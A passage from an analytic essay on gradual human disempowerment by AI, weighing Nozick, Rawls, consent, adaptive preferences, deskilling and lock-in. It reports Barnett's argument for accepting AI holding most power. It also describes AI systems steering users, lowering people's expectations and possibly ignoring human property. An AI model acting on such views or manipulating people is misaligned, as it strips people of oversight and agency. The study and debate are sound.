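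Nozick can answer with his account of voluntary choice. As *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) describes it, people who limit your options make your choice involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable everyone is. The most desirable woman and man marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last woman can marry only the last man or nobody. She would have preferred any of the other 25 men, but Nozick counts her choice as voluntary because the others had every right to marry each other. The office's customers likewise had every right to leave.

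Nozick makes one exception. He holds that nobody may own something in a way that leaves others worse off than if it had remained free for all to use, so the owner of the only waterhole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes. This might protect people who could no longer afford food, but it would do much less for rich people who had no influence.

Nozick's account may well show that nobody wronged the last customer, but not that she was free in the sense that made the first customer's agreement worth respecting. *The Limits of Background Justice* distinguishes two ways to read Rawls on this point. Either the agreements eventually stop meeting Nozick's standard of freedom, or that standard was never enough for real freedom. Nozick's definition of "voluntary" rules out the first reading, so Rawls's argument needs the second, and a reader who shares Nozick's view of freedom has no reason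 to accept it.

Rawls also directly rules out trading basic liberties, including equal political liberties, for economic gain, at least in reasonably favourable conditions. He asks that equally able and motivated citizens have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their class. These requirements would block many trades of agency for income. But if everyone gradually loses influence to AI systems at the same rate, citizens remain equal to each other. To object, Rawls would have to appeal to his requirement that the set of liberties be *fully adequate* as well as equal.

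### Whether agreeing to each step is agreeing to the whole

Someone who cares more about consent than property rights might argue that people who agreed to every step have agreed to the result. Sometimes this is nearly true. If Ruth accepts a handover only when it leaves her better off, considers all its effects and never changes her standards, the proof that good steps can't end badly applies to her own life. She will end up better off, and her agreement to the steps is good evidence that she would accept the overall change.

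A town that decides by majority vote doesn't have this protection. Suppose it has three groups of equal size and votes on three transfers:

| Group | First transfer | Second transfer | Third transfer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Parents | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Pensioners | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Every transfer passes by two to one, but all three groups end up worse off. If the town had voted on the three transfers together, everyone would have voted against them.

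Even someone who decides alone may not know enough to judge the combined effect of their choices. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that consent protects privacy poorly, partly because people agree to separate disclosures at different times. Each disclosure seems harmless, but companies can combine them to learn things that nobody meant to reveal. For example, if each answer to a yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining people, one answer leaves about four billion candidates, but 33 answers are enough to identify a single person on Earth.

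Ruth has the same difficulty with her assistant. With access to her calendar and bank account, it can book appointments and pay for them. Because it can also read her messages, it could probably predict which suggestions she will accept. She agreed to each kind of access for a good reason, but nobody asked her whether she wanted a system that could steer her so easily. Solove doesn't conclude that regulators should simply decide for people, because that would override the choices that consent was meant to protect. Forbidding people to delegate in order to protect human agency would have the same problem.

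In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended one such prohibition, arguing that the law is right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. His reason was that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and this choice ends that liberty. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free." Nozick disagreed. On whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, he wrote, "I believe that it would," because he thought people may transfer their liberty like other property.

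If Mill's objection applied only to contracts that take all of a person's liberty at once, it would not cover Ruth, because none of her 60 handovers makes her a slave. A buyer could then get around it by asking for a sixtieth at a time. But Mill thought his reasons applied more widely. He doubted that any agreement, except those about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw. This broader objection applies to Ruth from the first month. She may still hand over whatever she likes, as long as the terms let her take it back.

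Consent also covers only the people who gave it. If 2% of a town's residents die or leave each year and newcomers replace them, fewer than half of those who voted for the first transfer remain after 35 years. Most residents then live under an arrangement they never agreed to any part of. This is also true of constitutions, but people who inherit one can usually amend it.

### Whether the loss could be good for the world

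Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that losing power could be good. He made the argument in January 2025 in an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The Industrial Revolution cost the aristocracy much of its influence, and few people think this was bad. Because the economy was growing, individual aristocrats didn't have to become worse off, and many other people gained. Barnett thinks people could likewise prosper by trading with AI systems that don't share their goals. AI systems may also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. We are glad when children grow up and pursue their own aims, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, and he would extend the same attitude to AI systems. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls it largely arbitrary to favour human values over AI values.

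His claim is about relative loss. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he described a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living. He called that outcome OK and more or less the default, and distinguished it from a much worse one that he thought less likely.

It is arithmetically possible for people to grow richer while their share of the world's capital shrinks. Suppose people own 99% of it and earn 5% a year, while AI systems own 1% and earn 10%. If both reinvest everything, AI systems will own half after about 99 years, but people will be 125 times richer than at the start. After 200 years, people will own less than 1%, and their wealth will have grown about 17,000 times. They will be better off only if prices don't grow faster than their wealth. If AI systems want the same land and energy and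 bid up prices faster than that, people could be rich on paper but unable to afford food.

The figures also assume that people keep what they own. Another participant, Ian Turner, suggested that people who lost power would presumably also lose control of the law and the use of force. Barnett replied that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society, and that the law protects us anyway. Turner then asked how laws would bind superintelligent AI systems, and whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett is right that the law protects weak individuals today, but the judges, police officers and voters who uphold it are also weak individuals who need its protection. AI systems might have a similar reason to uphold it, or they might protect each other's property and ignore ours.

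Others draw the opposite lesson from the aristocracy. David Duvenaud, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly did not share in the new wealth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains how this could happen again. The best returns then came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and much of the growth went to new firms that started small and reinvested their profits. Investors today also can't buy a share of every new company.

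In the comments on that essay, one reader objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that most of the nobility is gone. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles, about 2% of its people, and the families still famous for their wealth are the ones that kept it. Nobody in the discussion had figures for what became of the rest, so the comparison can't show how a typical person would fare.

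The comparison also depends on what kind of power people lose. Aristocrats lost power over other people, who had good reason to want it back. Residents who can no longer govern their own town lose power over their own lives, without freeing anyone. If AI systems aren't conscious, they gain nothing that matters morally from holding power. But if they are conscious and people own them, people do have power over others, and Barnett's case becomes much stronger.

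One critic asked Barnett whether he was proposing "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over." This is a little unfair, since he wouldn't welcome a violent takeover or, presumably, a takeover by unconscious machines. It is harder to answer the critic's other point, that AI systems may not include us in their moral circle even if we include them in ours.

### Whether people have much power to lose

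A different argument for accepting the end state is that most people already live in it. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) points out that an ordinary person has almost no effect on the economy, elections, culture or technology, and is reasonably happy anyway. Such a person may not care if AI replaced the bankers and officials who shape their life, and their life might even improve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that reliably act in our interests.

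The point about ordinary people holds for each person but not for all of them together, so treating each person's share of power as nothing repeats the bandits' mistake about the beans. The essay grants that the change would be very bad for a unified humanity, but argues that individuals might not mind.

According to the essay, whether people would mind depends on what the new holders of power do. If a single AI system controlled everything and didn't care about people, it would have no reason to leave them anything. If there were many AI systems, some might be charitable, and all might respect existing property because each expected the others to. People would need very little. The observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies, so even a billionth of them would be at least 200 galaxies. But if the AI systems competed fiercely, they would gradually stop spending anything on people.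 The essay expresses hope that the systems would be intelligent enough to avoid such competition, but says it is very hard to be sure.

### Whether people would want to go back

Perhaps people dislike the end state only because it is unfamiliar. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) propose a test for *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They had in mind people who oppose raising human intelligence. If someone thinks that more of something would be bad but doesn't think that less of it would be good, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. Very few of the possible amounts can be the best, so without an explanation we should suspect bias.

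Suppose the council has made ten transfers and, out of attachment to what the town knows, opposes both making an eleventh and taking one back. It rightly fails the test, because on the earlier formula the eleventh transfer would gain the town 0.58 units. The same kind of attachment may lead people who grew up in a town with 90 transfers to oppose any change in either direction, although taking one matter back would gain them 2.58 units.

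Bostrom and Ord describe a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among several combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. So if people at the end of a series of steps didn't want to go back, that would be very weak evidence about whether the end was good. People's unwillingness today to go there is weak evidence for the same reason.

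In a stricter version, the *double reversal test*, the same person considers both sides. Suppose a fault stops the AI system from running some services, and the council temporarily compensates by transferring an equal number of other services to it. Once the fault is fixed, the system can run both sets. Should the council take back the services it transferred?

| Matters transferred before the fault | Value before the fault | Matters transferred if the council keeps the extra ones | Value then | Better choice |
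|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 8 | Keep them |
| 25 | 12.5 | 35 | 10.5 | Take them back |

If the council would keep the extra transfers, it has good reason to think it should have made them even without the fault. If it would take them back, its opposition to further transfers is more than attachment to the present. A real council doesn't know these values, but it can still ask whether it would keep the transfers.

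The test is much less useful for judging a whole series. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best point. A council with 10 transfers may be wrong to refuse the eleventh but right to refuse a jump to 100. In another footnote, they imagine repeating the double reversal until people are much more intelligent than today, and ask when anyone should have stopped. This may be a good argument about intelligence, but as a general method it would carry the council past its best position, because asking about one step at a time makes it easy to miss the first bad step.

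People can also pass the reversal test. Someone who thinks we already leave too much to recommendation algorithms wants to move in the other direction, so they have no special attachment to the present. Others can argue that the risks are unequal if a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken handover. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that there is another way to meet the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think. Bostrom and Ord offer the test only for judging consequences, so it can't show that a resident's objection to having a master, however kind, is a bias.

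### What the new holders of power would have to do

The arguments for accepting the end state rely to very different degrees on how the companies or AI systems in charge would behave.

| Argument | What has to be true | What it assumes about those who gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's principle | The start was just, and every step was voluntary in his sense | They respect other people's rights |
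| Consent | People could judge the whole series, and it binds nobody who didn't agree | They keep to the agreed terms |
| Barnett's argument | AI systems' interests matter, and people share enough of the growth | They stay peaceful, keep trading and uphold laws that protect people |
| People are already powerless | Losing collective power costs individuals little | They are generous or respect property, and don't compete too fiercely |

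Cohen's and Rawls's objections don't depend on those in power behaving badly. An owner who can choose the water company's board every year has power over the minority even if the water is excellent. Someone who accepts this can reject the end state without predicting any abuse, though they still have to decide how much prosperity is worth giving up to avoid it.

Barnett's argument and the one about powerlessness both depend on a forecast of how AI systems will behave once people can no longer replace them, and people can check only part of that forecast in advance. While people can still cancel a contract or change the law, an AI system may behave well because of its values or because they could replace it. Once they lose those powers, they will find out which it was, but they will be able to do little about it.

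## How people get used to each step

The people who judge a series of handovers also live through it, and their standards may change along the way. If their standards change, the proof that a series of good steps cannot end badly no longer applies.

People's standards can shift, and so can the state they use for comparison. Suppose a council starts with full authority over its town and each year hands over 5% of what remains.

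| Year | Authority left | Loss since last year | Loss over the past five years | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | – | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 5% | 23% | 23% |
| 14 | 49% | 5% | 23% | 51% |
| 30 | 21% | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| 45 | 9.9% | 5% | 23% | 90.1% |

A councillor who compares each year with the last sees the council lose the same small percentage of its authority every time. Comparing with five years earlier shows a larger loss, but from the fifth year on it is always about 23%, whether the council has most of its authority left or almost none. The loss she measures keeps growing only if she uses a fixed baseline, which means comparing every later year with the same chosen starting state.

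A moving comparison doesn't hide every kind of loss. If the council instead gave up 5% of its *original* authority each year, it would have 10% left after 18 years, and somebody would probably notice when the next transfer took half of that. The danger is greatest when each handover is proportional to what remains, as in a department ordered to automate 5% of its remaining decisions every year.

### Whether people accept gradually what they would reject at once

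People usually illustrate this problem with the story of a frog that sits in slowly heating water until it boils, though real frogs try to get out as the water warms. It is an open question whether people behave like the frog in the story, and one of the most direct experiments on it hasn't held up.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar that held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but one time in ten a computer checked the estimate, and they lost $5 if it was off by more than 10%. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. Those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them,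 and the others approved 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, those who had seen the gradual rise also made higher guesses of their own, averaging $11.14, compared with $10.23 for the others.

Bazerman no longer believes the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data behind their joint work, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original results. He added that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The paper can no longer serve as evidence that people treat gradual and abrupt dishonesty differently, though a failed replication doesn't prove that they treat the two alike.

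### How soon the unusual becomes normal

There is better evidence about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted by people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with that week's 1981–1990 average and counted the tweets about the weather. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold at cold times and places, or unusually hot where it was already hot and humid.

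Once a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer found the cold worth mentioning. This pattern fits a *shifting baseline*, a reference point that moves with the thing people measure against it. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the period between two and eight years earlier, mostly on the more recent of those years. When Moore and colleagues applied this baseline to projections of a century of high emissions, temperatures stayed only slightly above what people would expect, and about a quarter of the years would seem cooler than normal.

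The researchers also checked whether people had stopped minding extreme temperatures when they stopped remarking on them. They measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures made it more negative. This effect did not fade, even after five to ten years.

Tweets show what people think is worth saying, which isn't the same as what they believe, and nobody has done a similar study of agency. But if residents judged their council's authority by a baseline about five years old, they would see the 23% loss in the table every year and never anything worse. The finding about mood is also a reason not to treat silence as approval. Residents who no longer complain that they have no say may have stopped minding, or they may only have stopped expecting one. Mood helps to distinguish these two cases for the weather, but it may not for agency, since people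 can lose agency without feeling worse.

### Seeing the whole record

How people judge slow change depends on whether they can see all of it at once and on how the record is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues report experiments in which they told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

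On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, while those who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The first group even thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they hadn't seen any temperatures. In a test with 247 people and records from five real lakes, the impact ratings were 7.8 for the freezing records and 6.7 for the temperatures.

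Part of the explanation is an illusion of sudden change. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a freezing record thought it contained a sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although both kinds of data changed at a constant rate. People who believed they had seen a sudden change also rated the impact higher, at 7.6 compared with 6.7 for those who did not.

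A council could apply this finding by publishing, for each year, whether it overruled the AI system at least once. Residents would probably find a row of "no"s more alarming than a slowly falling percentage of decisions overruled. They may not judge the loss more accurately, though, since some of their alarm might come from the false impression that the change was sudden.

The people who saw only temperatures still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10, and in another of the experiments, people who saw such a graph gave higher ratings than people who saw no climate data. So people can recognise a gradual change when they are shown 80 years of it. Residents of a town that is slowly losing its powers can compare the present only with what they remember.

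### When people widen a category

Getting used to something doesn't always make people more tolerant of it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

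That study had only 21 usable participants, but later studies found the same effect. It persisted when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when the five most consistent participants were offered $10. It was about as strong when blue dots became rare suddenly as when they became rare gradually. In another study, people reviewed 240 proposals for scientific research. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

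This is the opposite of what the frog story predicts. If outrageous handovers became rare, people might start objecting to mild ones that they used to let pass. But a town on its way to gradual disempowerment is likely to see serious handovers more often. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, participants became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, residents who see serious handovers every month may stop counting borderline ones as serious.

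Decisions made by people do become rare in such a town, and if residents start counting more things as decisions, they may fail to see how much they have lost. A councillor might at first say she has made a decision only when she has worked out a plan herself. Later she might also count choosing between two plans that the AI system drew up, and later still approving the only plan it offered. She could then sincerely report that she decides about as much as ever. Nobody has tested this, and a finding about dots may not apply to town government.

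*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect depends on whether people learn if they were right. The researchers cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, participants widened their idea of blue, as before. When the computer told them after every answer whether it was correct, they narrowed it instead. The councillor is more like the participants without feedback, because nobody tells her after each meeting whether she really made a decision, whereas a baggage screener can find out whether a bag really contained a knife. If the analogy holds, she is more likely to err by widening her idea of a decision than by narrowing it.

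### How users rate the conversations that could disempower them

The closest we have to direct evidence about AI is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this problem.

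About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle posed a moderate or severe risk to users' agency, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and immediately came back for the next one. Within a single conversation, people who delegated actions mostly kept returning with new decisions that were no more important than the earlier ones.

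The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether any particular person came to rely on Claude more over the months. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common. People may have been handing over more to Claude, or a different mix of people may have been giving ratings. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

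Users approved of these conversations more often than average, but they gave far fewer thumbs-ups to those in which they had visibly acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own. These ratings don't establish that people approve at the time and regret it later, because each conversation was rated only once and nobody asked the same users again after a few weeks.

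Users who had visibly adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of what they now believed, and most expressed no regret. Under the study's definition, these users had been harmed, but their ratings did not show it.

Ratings also affect how assistants behave later, because developers train them on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, selecting the answers this model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much. So this kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't reliably correct it.

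### When the person making the comparison loses the skill

People can also misjudge a handover because they have become worse at the task since they gave it up. Suppose Ruth's skill at managing her money is 80 out of 100 and her assistant's is 82. She gains 2 points by handing the job over. After a year without practice, her own skill has dropped to 70. If she now considers taking the job back, she'll find that the assistant is 12 points better than she is, although it hasn't improved. Her original decision therefore seems better the longer she leaves the job to the assistant.

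*Brainrot* (2026) describes the loss of a skill as gradual and partial, so Ruth wouldn't suddenly find that she could no longer read a bank statement. Recent experiments suggest that such loss does happen, at least over short periods. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with help from a simulated AI assistant, which the researchers later took away. People asked for help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their later performance depended more on how much reasoning they had still done themselves than on how often they had asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have done worse partly because weaker solvers needed more help.

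*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some learners received feedback that encouraged them to think about their own thinking. They asked the AI system for complete answers less often and did better when working without it. Offering a reward had neither effect. The feedback may have improved their performance directly, as well as by reducing how much work they handed over. Still, the result suggests that loss of skill depends on how much of the work people hand over, not just on whether they have an assistant.

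There is less evidence about what happens over years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people performed worse after a session with an AI assistant. It presents this as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but the result doesn't show that a society would lose the ability to govern itself. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews the research and cautions that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking don't establish that anyone's skills have declined. It also cites an OECD report on studies in which people did better while they had generative AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access.

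The same review describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done. If Ruth misjudged her own ability in a similar way, she might hand over more of her finances believing she could easily take them back, and discover how much she had forgotten only when she tried.

### If people at the end approve

Suppose that after all hundred transfers the townspeople say they like things as they are. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this kind of approval in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that shift to fit what people can get, without their noticing or intending it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did. If people have come to want only what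 is available to them, having what they want is little evidence that they are well off.

The council's numbers can be used to work out how far such a shift might go. On the original formula, the *n*th transfer costs (2*n* − 1)/50 units of agency and gains 1 unit. Suppose the councillors give agency its full weight for the first 25 transfers. After that they gradually stop caring, so that at the *n*th transfer they give it only 25/*n* of its original weight. By the 50th transfer they care half as much as they did at the start, and by the 100th a quarter as much. Each transfer after the 25th then seems to cost

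(2*n* − 1)/50 × 25/*n* = 1 − 1/(2*n*),

which is always slightly less than the 1 unit it gains. The councillors therefore approve all hundred transfers, and never make a mistake by the standard they hold at the time.

| Standard | Gain from all 100 transfers | Loss of agency | Net value | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The councillors' at the start | 100 | 200 | −100 | After 25 transfers |
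| The councillors' at the end | 100 | 50 | +50 | After 100 transfers |

By the final standard, the town has stopped at exactly the right place. The verdicts the councillors gave along the way add up to about +13, which isn't the value of the whole change by either standard.

One reason to prefer the earlier standard is that the transfers did not shape it. If people would have come to approve of the last state whatever it was like, their approval is no evidence that it is good. Relying on the later standard would also reward anyone who can change what people want. A company that ran the town badly could be judged better by lowering the residents' expectations instead of improving its services, and an AI system that talks to the residents every day would be well placed to lower them.

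But the people at the start had also adapted to the town they grew up in, and the reversal test gives a reason to distrust their attachment to it. They had never tried the alternative either. Parents who arranged their children's marriages might have considered the end of that custom a terrible loss of control, but few of their descendants want the custom back.

The argument for the later standard is that the people who hold it have to live in the result and know what it is like. We don't usually let earlier generations decide how the living should feel about their own lives. Dismissing the residents' contentment would also take one more judgment away from them. But their experience may be as one-sided as that of the people at the start, because residents who have never governed themselves don't know what they are missing.

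Someone who trusts neither standard can ask how the preference arose. Elster distinguished adapting from learning, partly by what happens when the old options return. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she goes back to the village and still prefers the city, she has probably learned something. If she prefers whichever place she happens to live in, she has only adapted to her circumstances. A council that still had the means to take back a few services could run a similar test by doing so for some years and then asking residents which arrangement they preferred.

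Another way to avoid choosing between the two standards is to ask what people can do rather than what they prefer. Pettit's account of domination offers one such standard, which doesn't change as people get used to each step. But the standard still has to be defended, and people who find the defence convincing also grew up at some point in the series, so what they are used to may have shaped their judgement too.

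The council doesn't have to settle the question for the first 25 transfers, because its earlier and later standards both count each one as an improvement. The standards disagree only about the other 75. For those, how much the residents' approval counts should depend on what they know and what they can still choose. Their approval is good evidence that they are better off if they have lived under both arrangements and could return to the old one, but weak evidence, even when sincere, if they have known only the new arrangement and can't leave it.

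## Steps that cannot be undone

Before people leave an old arrangement, it also matters whether they could return to it. Suppose a council closes the office that trains its building inspectors, because an AI system now does the inspections. The inspections don't get worse that day, and the town saves money. But if the system starts making mistakes in ten years, nobody in the town will know how to inspect a building. The harm is that the town can no longer go back to human inspectors, and a council that only compares inspections before and after the closure will miss it.

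*Lock-in* is a condition in which earlier steps have made it impossible or very difficult to go back. It can happen without force, and even when the arrangement was never the best one. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences lists sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others among its usual causes. American railways, for example, used more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War. The Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard, and any company that later preferred another width would have had to replace its track and trains.

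A return can count as one without restoring exactly what was there before. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about civilisations that recover from a collapse, and it applies to towns too. Closing the council's training office would lock in very little if the council could hire inspectors from a neighbouring county, but a great deal if every county in the region had closed its own office.

### The value of waiting

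Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody can undo the development and nobody yet knows what the land is worth. They showed that the chance of learning more later is a reason to leave the land alone for now. Economists call this value of keeping a choice open *quasi-option value*, or loosely *option value*. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and an opportunity to learn.

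Suppose the council could hand its building permits to an AI system, and consider two five-year periods. In the first, the town gains 2 units of benefit from the handover. In the second, it is equally likely to gain another 6 or lose 8, perhaps because the system's operator starts to favour its own clients. By the end of the first period, the council will know which outcome to expect because it can watch other towns, even if it has kept control of its own permits.

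| What the council does | Total if the second period goes well | Total if it goes badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, then decides | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Hands over now, can take permits back | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Hands over now, can't take them back | 8 | −6 | 1 |

If the council can take the permits back, it should hand them over now, because it gains 2 units and can still avoid the loss. If it can't, it should wait, because waiting has an expected value of 3 and handing them over now has an expected value of 1. A council that compares handing them over now only with never doing so will go ahead, because that is the better of the two, and the town will be 2 units worse off on average than if the council had waited.

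Waiting is worth 3 only because the council learns something. Without new information, it would decline the handover in the second period, when the average result is a loss of 1, and waiting would be worth 0. The difference, 3 − 0 = 3, is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the net advantage of waiting over committing now, here 3 − 1 = 2.

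Most handovers fall between the last two rows of the table. If taking the permits back would cost 3 units, handing them over now is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, which is better than waiting. At a cost of 4, the two options are equally good, and above that the council should wait. The cost of taking the permits back includes finding people who can do the work as well as cancelling the contract.

Waiting also means giving up benefits, which in the example are the 2 units the town could have gained in the first period. If that gain were more than 4, the council should commit at once, even if it could not reverse the decision. A hospital may be in this position with a system that would save lives now, and the deaths it fails to prevent while it waits are as irreversible as any handover.

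The result also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. If the council can learn only by handing over permits, even the irreversible handover is better than waiting. A trial would be better still if handing over one district with a tenth of the permits is enough to reveal how the second period will go. Even if the council never gets that district back, the trial is worth 0.1 for the district plus 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the informed choice about the rest, or 2.8 in total.

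But a trial in one district can't show how the handover would affect a town that had also given up its budget, planners and schools. Information also doesn't help a council that can no longer act on it, or one whose standards have changed in the meantime.

### How losses of leverage reinforce each other

The account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues is largely about how one loss makes the next harder to prevent. The main loop runs between the economy and the state:

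1. Firms replace workers with AI systems. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. As wages fall, people have less money with which to influence what firms produce, and strikes lose their force.
2. Governments that live on AI profits instead of taxes on people's work have less reason to pay for schools or heed voters, much like *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income.
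3. Governments replace officials, police officers and soldiers as well. Even dictators have needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. AI systems under a government's control would weaken that check, and could help it to predict and stop protests.
4. People with less leverage over the state find it harder to win laws that protect their economic position, such as taxes on AI profits. The companies that gain from automation have more money for lobbying. Firms replace more workers, and the loop starts again.

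Culture may also shift in favour of AI systems. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI, and people with AI partners have a personal reason to want less stigma around such relationships. If public opinion does shift this way, voters may stop asking for the protections they would need.

Fixing one part of the loop can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People are no longer poor, but their economic security now depends on a government that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

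Beliefs can also get locked in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model of *N* participants, both people and AI systems, who estimate some quantity and partly trust each other's estimates. The result depends on (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where the two λs measure how far the people and the AI systems trust each other. In simulations, the group's belief moved towards the truth when this product was 0.9, but settled on something false in every run when it was 1.1. With 101 participants, raising both λs from 0.095 to 0.105 is enough to cause this change. Real people have more ways to check their beliefs than the model allows, but it shows how a slight increase in trust could leave a group unable to correct itself.

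The loop between economy and state may have a similar critical value. Suppose that for every unit of leverage people lose, they lose a further *g* units after one trip round the loop. If *g* is 0.5, an initial loss of 1 unit is followed by losses of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If *g* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *g* is 1.1, each loss is bigger than the one before, until people have no leverage left. So even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about every link in the loop, people might lose only somewhat more than they first gave up. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on the strength of the loop, which it does not estimate.

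### Why the sixtieth handover costs more than the first

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which a series of moderate harms gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual *decisive* hypothesis, in which a single superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe.

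Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break into networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

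The period before the attack is the important part of the account. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, each disruption takes away 10, and people restore 8 before the next one. They seem to be coping. After 36 disruptions they have 28 units left, so a shock of 30, which they would once have survived easily, is now too much for them. People would probably blame the shock, and each earlier disruption would look minor in comparison. If they had restored all 10 units each time, the same shock would have left them with 70.

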